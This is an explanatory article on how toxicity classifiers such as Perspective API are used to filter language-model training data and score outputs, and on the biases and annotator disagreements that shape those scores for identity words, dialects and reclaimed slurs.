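# How the choice of toxicity measure shapes conclusions about safe training data mixtures

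## What is a toxicity measure, and where does it enter decisions about training data?

A toxicity measure is any procedure that assigns a text a number or a yes-or-no label for how rude, hostile or abusive it is. News sites were the first to want such measures. Google's *When computers learn to swear*, which accompanied the launch of a toxicity-scoring tool called Perspective API, explained that sorting millions of reader comments by hand cost so much that many sites closed their comment sections. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use the same kind of tool to choose training text, and researchers use it to evaluate what the trained models write. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and counted 29 that filtered training data with it and 61 that evaluated language models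 with it.

### One web page's route through a model

A page on a football forum might show two fans arguing and swearing at each other. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, saves the page to an archive such as Common Crawl, which many developers use. The developer then combines web text with other material, and the proportions of the different kinds and sources make up the data mixture. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026 and lists public web data, material from partners, synthetic text from other models and text by human writers. The total exceeds 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI says it filtered this material for quality and safety, but does not give the proportions or any threshold.

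The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, reduces 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. A list of banned words in web addresses removes only about 1% of the pool. The other checks, on length, repetition and language, screen for unusable text, not offensive text.

If the forum page gets through, a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, may then score it. *Apertus* (2025) describes a multilingual model whose developers convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. A small neural network, trained separately for each language on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples, turns those numbers into a score. The developers then remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in every language. A fixed threshold, meaning a score above which a text counts as toxic, removes much of a foul-mouthed collection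 and little of a polite one. The Apertus rule removes the same share of both, so whether it removes the forum page depends on how the other documents in that language score. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, scored pretraining documents for harmfulness, removed those above a fixed threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. The choice of threshold involved a tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

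The next step is pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the remaining text and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch. If the forum page is in the data, its vocabulary and quarrel shift those numbers very slightly. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for answers that people prefer.

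Finally, researchers test the trained model. The test suite in *aiXamine* (2025) gives the model toxic prompts and uses Perspective to score its completions. Completions scoring 0.5 or higher count as unsafe, and the rest as safe. Perspective is the judge here, the general term for whatever labels a model's outputs in an evaluation. An error in the judge changes what researchers believe about the model, unlike an error in the data filter, which changes what the model can learn.

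### What can serve as a measure

The simplest toxicity measure is a word list. To filter training data for a small German model, *From Data to Device* (2026) counts the words in each text that appear on a public list of obscenities and discards the text if they make up more than one word in 200 (0.005). This removes a 400-word forum page with three swearwords but keeps one with a single swearword. The ratio is meant to spare documents with isolated profanity, which a rule based on a single match would delete.

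Trained classifiers learn from texts that people or other programs have already labelled. A high score does not have to lead to deletion. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese models, moved 2.9 million documents into a separate subset that researchers can study. Other projects would presumably have considered deleting most of these documents.

A guard model is a language model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. Changing the policy changes the measure without retraining the model, so whoever writes the policy defines what counts as harm. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate than its own open guard model.

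Researchers can also ask a general language model for a toxicity rating. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five such models rate 5,000 news-site comments, varying only whether the scale used whole numbers or decimals, few points or many, and negative values or none. They converted all ratings to a common range and divided it into three equal categories, from not toxic to extremely toxic. Changing the scale moved 29% to 40% of the comments into a different category, depending on which feature changed. Some of these shifts came from using negative values, since negative toxicity means little and the models appeared to treat zero as "not toxic" when it was the midpoint. But even the least disruptive change moved 29%, and adding detailed scoring criteria to the prompt hardly reduced the shifts.

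Most of these tools imitate human rating, which is too slow for a training corpus. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used Perspective instead because there were at least 80 gigabytes of text to score.

Some developers filter text by its source without examining the text itself, as with the banned web addresses in *Olmo 3*. This can leave plenty of text that a classifier would flag. OpenAI used a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities when it collected the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, yet Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of those documents scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of the collection. The comparison does not show that the blocklist did harm, because the two collections cover different periods.

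### Perspective API and the meaning of its score

Jigsaw, a Google unit, has offered the Perspective API for free since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". Research usually refers to six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Jigsaw's page also lists a seventh, "sexually explicit". Severe toxicity gives less weight to milder uses of strong language, and identity attack covers derogatory statements about a person's group. Most studies keep only the general toxicity score.

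That score is based on crowdworkers' votes. According to ModsysML's *Google*, a page that copies Jigsaw's developer documentation, three to ten crowdworkers judge each comment, and its label is the share who tag it as toxic, so six out of ten gives 0.6. A neural network then learns to predict the label from the text alone. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with 38 million training records. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labels don't match the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, because the instructions to the crowdworkers require only one of the two.

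Jigsaw interprets a score of 0.7 to mean that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Under this interpretation, the score predicts how many readers would agree that a comment is toxic, not how severe it is, so a crude insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss.

Researchers disagree about whether Jigsaw's toxicity score can be read as a probability. Gehman and colleagues read it that way because Jigsaw calibrates the score, adjusting the raw output to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real corpus, so a score does not measure prevalence, severity or agreement among raters.

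A simple calculation shows what the objection means for a data filter. If the calibration is perfect on the balanced collection, 70% of the texts scoring 0.7 there are toxic, so a toxic text is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. When the same classifier scores a web corpus in which 2% of documents are toxic, the odds that a document scoring 0.7 is toxic are 2.3 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.05, so fewer than one in twenty such documents would be toxic. At a score of 0.9, about 16% would be. The numbers will differ in real corpora because web pages do not resemble news comments, but the direction of the effect is consistent with Jigsaw's advice. The documentation on ModsysML's page suggests thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9 for social scientists who study harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for anyone filtering data, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias.

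Perspective also scores each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. Hartmann and colleagues add that it scored only the first 501 characters of an input, so it would miss abuse further down a long page unless the developer had split the page up. It may also work better on some kinds of text than others. When three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged 100 web documents, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time, and their judgments had a correlation of 0.83 with its scores. On 100 texts that GPT-2 had written, agreement fell to 80% and the correlation to 0.65.

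### Toxic, hateful, offensive, unsafe

A construct is the explicitly defined idea a measure is meant to capture, and an operationalization is the procedure that turns that idea into numbers. Perspective's toxicity score operationalizes a construct about rudeness and its effect on conversation, but researchers often use the score to study other constructs.

Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of labelled social media posts in African languages, limits the term to public speech that expresses hate or encourages violence towards people because of characteristics such as race, religion or gender. The football fans' swearing is toxic by Perspective's definition but isn't hate speech by this one. Sources also disagree about whether swearing is offensive in itself. *AfriHate* classes swearing and profanity as abusive and offensive language, while *Mitigating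 Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a benchmark for labelling toxic language, distinguishes offensiveness, which it links to an intention to denigrate, from the mere use of swearwords. A cheerful "that was fucking brilliant" is therefore offensive only under *AfriHate*'s scheme.

Whether content is unsafe depends on a policy, and much unsafe content is polite. Polite instructions for an attack, for example, would score low on toxicity but fail any safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate", the share of responses that do not violate the company's safety policies, in areas that include self-harm and violence. Doing well on either this measure or a toxicity measure would not establish that a model does well on the other.

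Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, go further and argue that none of these labels belongs to a text in isolation. The same slur can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity within a group, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderator's decision. They propose defining toxicity by the stress a message causes in a particular audience. This definition addresses a weakness of scoring isolated text, but it is hard to apply to billions of crawled documents with no record of their audience.

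### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

*RealToxicityPrompts*, a benchmark for comparing models, helped make Perspective the usual tool for scoring their outputs. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from English web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective. They drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, because a random sample would have contained few toxic sentences. They then split each sentence in two and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts score 0.5 or more on their own, and about 77,000 score less.

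A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. It samples its words partly at random, so the continuations differ, and Perspective scores them all. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of continuation $j$ to prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k = 25$. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score for each prompt, averaged over prompts:

$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}$$

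The toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation at or above 0.5:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} s_{ij}\ge 0.5\right]$$

For GPT-2, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.75 after toxic prompts and 0.51 after non-toxic ones, and the toxicity probabilities were 0.88 and 0.48. Both metrics depend only on the most toxic of 25 continuations, so the 0.48 does not mean that GPT-2 answers harmless prompts with abuse half the time. If every continuation independently had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be $1 - 0.974^{25}$, or about 0.48. Prompts differ in practice, so the true rate per continuation may well be higher, but it can't be calculated from the metric alone.

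How a researcher combines toxicity scores can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose all 25 of model A's continuations of a prompt score 0.30, while 24 of model B's score 0.05 and one scores 0.90. Model A has the higher average score (0.30 versus 0.084), but model B has the higher maximum (0.90 versus 0.30).

| Summary of the 25 scores | Model A | Model B | Less toxic model |
|---|---|---|---|
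| Mean | 0.30 | 0.084 | B |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.90 | A |
| At least one score of 0.5 or more | no | yes | A |
| Share of scores at 0.5 or more | 0% | 4% | A |
| Share of scores at 0.25 or more | 100% | 4% | B |

B's mean is (24 × 0.05 + 0.90)/25 = 0.084, less than a third of A's, but its maximum is three times A's. The last two rows show that changing only the threshold can also change which model looks less toxic. If a developer had trained A and B on different data mixtures, B's mixture would look safer by mean score and A's by either of the *RealToxicityPrompts* metrics, even with the same classifier and the same 50 texts. The mean suits a developer who worries about the general tone of a model's answers, while the maximum is a better guide for a product in which one vicious reply does most of the damage.

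## Why do toxicity classifiers penalise dialects and identity words?

A toxicity classifier learns which features of a text tend to accompany the label "toxic", and a word can accompany that label without being hostile. This often happens with words for groups that other people insult. Suppose that 10% of the comments in a classifier's training data are toxic, and that such a word appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.25% of the others. In 100,000 comments, 300 toxic ones and 225 harmless ones then contain the word, so the word alone implies a 300/525, or 57%, chance of toxicity. As a formula, with $w$ for the word:

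$$P(\text{toxic}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(w\mid\text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})+P(w\mid\text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless})}$$

The 57% figure is accurate for the training data, but it is a poor guide to whether a comment is toxic when a man mentions in it that he is gay, since most people who use the word about themselves mean no harm. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the feature predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a text toxic. A neural network processes words in context and could learn to tell harmless uses of the word from toxic ones, but only if its training data include enough harmless examples.

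### Identity words

The numbers above are close to real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) studied a classifier that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score, so the researchers counted how often identity words appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below applies the formula to their published, rounded counts and assumes that 9.6% of comments are toxic, as in their test sample.

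| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

To find out what the classifier had learned from this imbalance, the researchers wrote templates such as "I hate all [identity]" and "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". Filling the gaps with about 50 identity words gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated each word's false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences containing the word that the classifier marked as toxic. Every word appears in the same templates, so differences in what the sentences say about each group can't explain differences in the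 rates.

The researchers then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, enough to bring the toxic share of texts containing each word into line with the rest of the data. Retraining on the expanded data shrank the total gap between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate by 29%. Adding 4,620 random passages instead made the gap slightly larger, so the improvement did not come simply from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the error, although most of the gap remained.

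### Measuring the error group by group

A false positive rate depends on the threshold, and developers choose different thresholds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means that the classifier ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The paper calculates three versions for each group, which differ in whether each of the two texts mentions the group or comes from the "background", the texts that do not mention it.

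| Metric | Toxic text from | Harmless text from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier cannot separate toxic from harmless texts about this group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | the background | the group | Harmless texts about the group outscore real abuse elsewhere, which leads to false positives |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | the group | the background | Abuse of the group scores below harmless texts elsewhere, which leads to missed abuse |

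The cross-group versions matter because a classifier can rank texts about a group correctly among themselves while scoring them all too high. The first version of Perspective's toxicity model came close to this. On template sentences containing "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 and its BNSP AUC was 1.0, but its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time.

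Jigsaw trained a later version with the balancing method that Dixon and colleagues developed. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". Another metric, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, barely changed for "gay", and those containing the word still scored as more toxic than the others about 97% of the time. A filter with a high threshold might keep them anyway, but lowering the threshold would remove them before comparable sentences about other groups.

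Borkan and colleagues asked crowdworkers which identities 450,000 online comments referred to. Performance was worse on these real comments than on the templates, and it varied more between groups. The new version improved mainly on short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most balancing text. It did not improve on comments about Black or Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no such text.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) reweights training examples instead of adding text, and its results are comparable to those of methods that change the data. The method still needs a list of identity words. It corrects only for a skewed sample, so any wrong labels remain in the data.

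### African American English

Wrong labels are a particular concern for African American English, a family of English dialects spoken by many Black Americans, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Suppose 10% of tweets in every dialect are toxic, but annotators unfamiliar with African American English mark a fifth of its harmless tweets as toxic. They will label 28% of its tweets toxic (10% plus a fifth of 90%), compared with 10% of other tweets. A tweet with a harmless feature found only in the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "she at the library", then has a 28% chance of being labelled toxic. A classifier that reproduces these labels will look accurate, because the labels used to test it contain the same mistake.

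In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to recognise words typical of different populations. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

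Classifiers trained on these collections reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection marked 46% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for language typical of white Americans. To check that the result did not depend on estimated dialect, the researchers also used tweets by 4,132 survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

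Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about dialect or race changes how people label tweets. They paid crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% for those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those given the race prompt. Only the race prompt significantly reduced how often workers said that a tweet offended them personally.

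The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so differences in content cannot explain the drop. The lower figures are not necessarily correct, since three-quarters of the workers were white and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators' own beliefs also influence labels. Still, the experiment shows that part of what a classifier learns as "toxic" depends on what annotators knew about the speaker.

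Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether the problem was limited to a few datasets. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets and ran all five classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used Black-aligned or white-aligned language. Every classifier assigned at least one negative label significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The gaps were largest for the classifier trained on a dataset that Davidson and Weber had helped create in 2017. It labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets offensive and 4.9% hateful, compared with 6.5% and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets.

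Davidson and colleagues attribute part of this to how researchers collect tweets. Abuse is rare, so the creators of the 2017 dataset searched for terms from a list of hate words. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search returned a disproportionate number of tweets in the dialect. Many of these tweets contained words that annotators then called offensive. A dataset can therefore link a dialect to toxicity before annotation begins.

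### Could the differences be real?

A classifier may mark more of one group's texts as toxic because more of that group's sampled texts are toxic. This partly explains the higher rates for identity words. In the collection by Borkan and colleagues, crowdworkers labelled 28% of the comments about homosexuality as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, because people who write about gay people online often attack them. A perfect classifier would also flag these comments at more than three times the overall rate.

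Bias is harder to establish for dialect. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and say that testing this would require a deep understanding of norms around profanity. Davidson and colleagues concede that their results might reflect real differences between the two sets of tweets. The model that estimates dialect may also rely on some of the same words that annotators treat as offensive, which would exaggerate the link between dialect and toxicity.

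To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. One was the n-word spelled with a final "a", which many African Americans use casually. It appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. However, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled nearly all tweets with the word as either hateful or offensive, whichever group had written them, so the test could not detect a dialect effect in that classifier.

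The n-word does not explain the overall gap, though. The same classifier flagged about 22% of all Black-aligned tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones. The n-word and "bitch", the other word the researchers tested, appear in too few tweets to account for more than three or four points of that 14-point gap. The rest could come from other swearwords or from harmless features of the dialect, but the researchers did not examine which features their classifiers used. One result suggests that harmless features matter. Among tweets containing the n-word, another classifier labelled Black-aligned ones sexist 1.5 times as often as white-aligned ones, although the word has nothing to do with sex.

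Comparing false positive rates is better than comparing flag rates, because it uses only texts that somebody has judged harmless. But those judgements often come from the same annotators whose errors are in question. Also, a classifier that has correctly learned that one group's sample contains more abuse will tend to wrongly flag more of that group's harmless texts.

Paired sentences avoid both difficulties by keeping the content fixed. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives the example of a toxicity model that scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. With a threshold of 0.7, a moderator using this model would remove only the first. Dialect pairs are harder to construct because someone has to know that the two phrasings mean the same thing. Sap and colleagues took theirs from a linguist's work. Perspective scored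 "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, but it scored "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%.

Pairs show that a classifier responds to wording, but researchers need natural texts judged by people who know the dialect to measure how much of a gap in real data this explains. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that the open classifier toxic-bert gave 10,000 tweets in African American English an average toxicity score of 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 in Standard American English. Ghimire calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but acknowledges that some may not have been. The median score for the African American English tweets was only about 0.05, so much of the difference came from a minority of high-scoring tweets, which annotators who know the dialect would need to read.

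### Reclaimed slurs

Even a knowledgeable annotator may need to know who is speaking to judge a reclaimed slur. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) discusses "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that many LGBTQ people use with one another to cope with hostility. The study scored tweets by prominent American drag queens, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that a considerable number of the drag queens got higher toxicity scores than white nationalists did. The comparison combines two errors, since a classifier can score friendly rudeness too high and politely worded racism too low.

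*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured how the speaker's identity affects whether people judge a text containing a slur to be harmful. The researchers turned tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender or non-binary annotators then judged the texts twice, once as if the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once as if the author did not. They considered 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

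The correct label for roughly two-thirds of these texts therefore depends on who wrote them. A classifier that sees only the text must give it the same label whoever the author is, so it will be wrong for some authors. Better training data cannot remove this error, although some texts contain clues about the author, such as the word "us". Dorn and colleagues tested 464 texts in which both annotators saw such clues. Only 8% of the texts that Perspective flagged were harmful, as were 4% of those flagged by Detoxify, an open classifier.

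These percentages look worse than they are because very few of the 464 texts were harmful. The published figures are consistent with about 15. If so, Perspective wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless texts and Detoxify nearly half. Detoxify was also at a disadvantage because the researchers built the templates from tweets it had already rated as highly toxic. The study shows how classifiers handle difficult cases, but it does not measure how common such cases are in ordinary text.

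### The hostility that classifiers miss

The same mechanism raises the score of a harmless sentence that contains a suspicious word and lowers the score of a hostile sentence that doesn't. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate, which relies on the reader's background knowledge, and that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, compared with 0.97 for the English equivalent. In the study by Sap and colleagues, a classifier trained on the larger collection made a similar error with white-aligned tweets. It classified as normal 30.5% of those that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of the corresponding tweets in African American English.

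ToxiGen (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) is a test set for implicit hate. It contains about 274,000 statements on 13 minority groups, written by the language model GPT-3. Nearly all of them avoid slurs and swearwords, and about half the statements on each group are toxic and half harmless, so a classifier cannot rely on profanity or the name of the group to tell which are toxic.

HateCheck, an earlier test suite, takes the opposite approach by pairing hateful and harmless sentences that share a slur or swearword. According to Sabadin and colleagues, the four systems its creators tested correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless profanity such as "That's a great fucking idea". This is probably because casual swearing is common in harmless training text and reclaimed slurs are rare, which fits the arithmetic at the start of this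 section.

Sabadin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure false positives and missed abuse together. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging harmless speech in a dialect also lets through more abuse aimed at its speakers. A classifier that works poorly in a language may flag almost nothing in it, so it will look fair to anyone who checks only for false positives.

### Do language models used as judges do better?

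A general language model is trained on far more text than a toxicity classifier, and a researcher can tell it who the author is. Dorn and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, all now several generations old. Given only the text and a definition of harm, the models relied heavily on the slur itself. The particular slur in a text, out of eight, explained at least 19% of the variation in the models' scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. By the same calculation as above, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged around 60% of the harmless texts among the 464 with clues about the author, far more than Perspective did.

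Telling the models that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped more. When LLaMA 2 judged the full set of texts as the work of group members, the share of its flags that were correct rose from 19% to 40%, so most were still wrong. A researcher scoring anonymous web text or a model's own output would also have no author to describe.

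Newer evidence is mixed and less direct. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of queer slang from subtitles, podcasts and Reddit. Hate speech detectors rated slang from African American and Latine communities as more toxic than slang with no specified ethnic origin. The paper also compared language models trained on different data mixtures and found that those that showed the least stereotyping of queer people tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. A model chosen to judge toxicity because it does well on a standard bias test could therefore still misinterpret queer slang.

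Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful texts from similar harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the languages with the best and worst results grew. The study compares languages, not dialects of English, and neither it nor *SLAyiNG* establishes how the strongest models of 2026 would rate the same statement in African American and Standard American English. Researchers who replace Perspective with such a model can check this with paired sentences before using its scores.

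## Whose judgement do toxicity labels record?

To label comments, a developer writes guidelines, shows each comment to several annotators, often three to five, and combines their answers. A majority vote gives a yes or no, and a mean gives the share of annotators who marked the comment toxic, such as 0.6. Suppose five annotators label five comments, with 1 for toxic. Two of the comments insult a group in coded language, and only annotator E belongs to that group.

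| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority label | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded insult 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | harmless | 0.2 |
| Coded insult 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | harmless | 0.2 |
| Clumsy joke 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | harmless | 0.2 |
| Clumsy joke 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | harmless | 0.2 |
| Open abuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | toxic | 1.0 |

E recognised both insults, while the single votes against the jokes may be slips. Neither the majority label nor the mean, which is 0.2 for all four comments, shows this difference. With more annotators, a majority would be even less likely to label the insults toxic. If the group makes up a fifth of a large pool, and only its members recognise the insult, a random panel of five will produce a majority for "toxic" about 6% of the time. With 25 annotators, the chance falls below 0.1%.

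Using the highest rating instead would preserve E's judgement, but also any mistakenly high rating. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) considered this rule in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* but chose the median, because one outlier among five raters often determined the maximum.

### Beliefs about race and speech

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined which annotators find which texts toxic. In one study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained ordinary swearwords. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

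Participants also answered questions about seven attitudes, including how harmful they thought hate speech was, whether they thought offensive speech should be unrestricted, and whether they held racist beliefs. The researchers measured racist beliefs with an established scale covering denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The table gives correlations from the study with 641 participants. A dash means the researchers reported no significant link.

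| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated offensive | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English posts rated racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 | – |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – |
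| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 | – |
| There is one correct English | −0.15 | −0.17 | – |

The correlation of −0.57 means that differences in racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators in how racist they found the anti-Black posts. The links were weaker in the study with 571 posts, which measured each attitude with a single question.

The evidence on African American English is much weaker. In the study with 641 participants, no attitude was significantly linked to how offensive people found posts in the dialect. In the other study, conservatives and traditionalists rated such posts somewhat more offensive, but the posts could also contain swearwords or slurs. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect. Hiring more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to correct dialect errors in training labels,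 although telling annotators about a tweet's dialect did change their ratings in the 2019 experiment.

Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the annotators' ratings. For anti-Black posts, the correlation between Perspective's scores and racism ratings was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers take it as a sign that Perspective underestimates anti-Black content, but a correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it can't show that either is too low.

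### Raters with different identities and experiences

For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited American raters into three pools: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news-site comments. On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times the African American pool's.

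The pools disagreed more about particular comments than these averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was similar. The differences ran in both directions about equally often, so they largely cancelled out. Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' means matched. Two random panels of five raters would sometimes differ by a point by chance, so raters' identity does not explain the whole 12%. But the study may understate the effect of raters' identity, because the recruiters selected people whose answers on a screening test best matched the researchers' answers.

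Kumar and colleagues found larger differences among 17,280 Americans, each of whom rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, enough to raise a flagging rate of 30% to about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not, but 0.78 times as high for people who had witnessed it, perhaps because witnesses become desensitised. Gender made no significant difference.

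Raters gave identical scores to only 15% of the comments, but the researchers had oversampled comments that people tend to disagree about. Raters also said they would not want to see 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic. A filter that deletes everything labelled "toxic" therefore applies a stricter rule than many of the raters would.

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations with a chatbot, has far more raters per item. In one part of it, 123 Americans, recruited to balance age and ethnicity, each rated all 350 conversations (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. A rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems was counted as judging the conversation unsafe.

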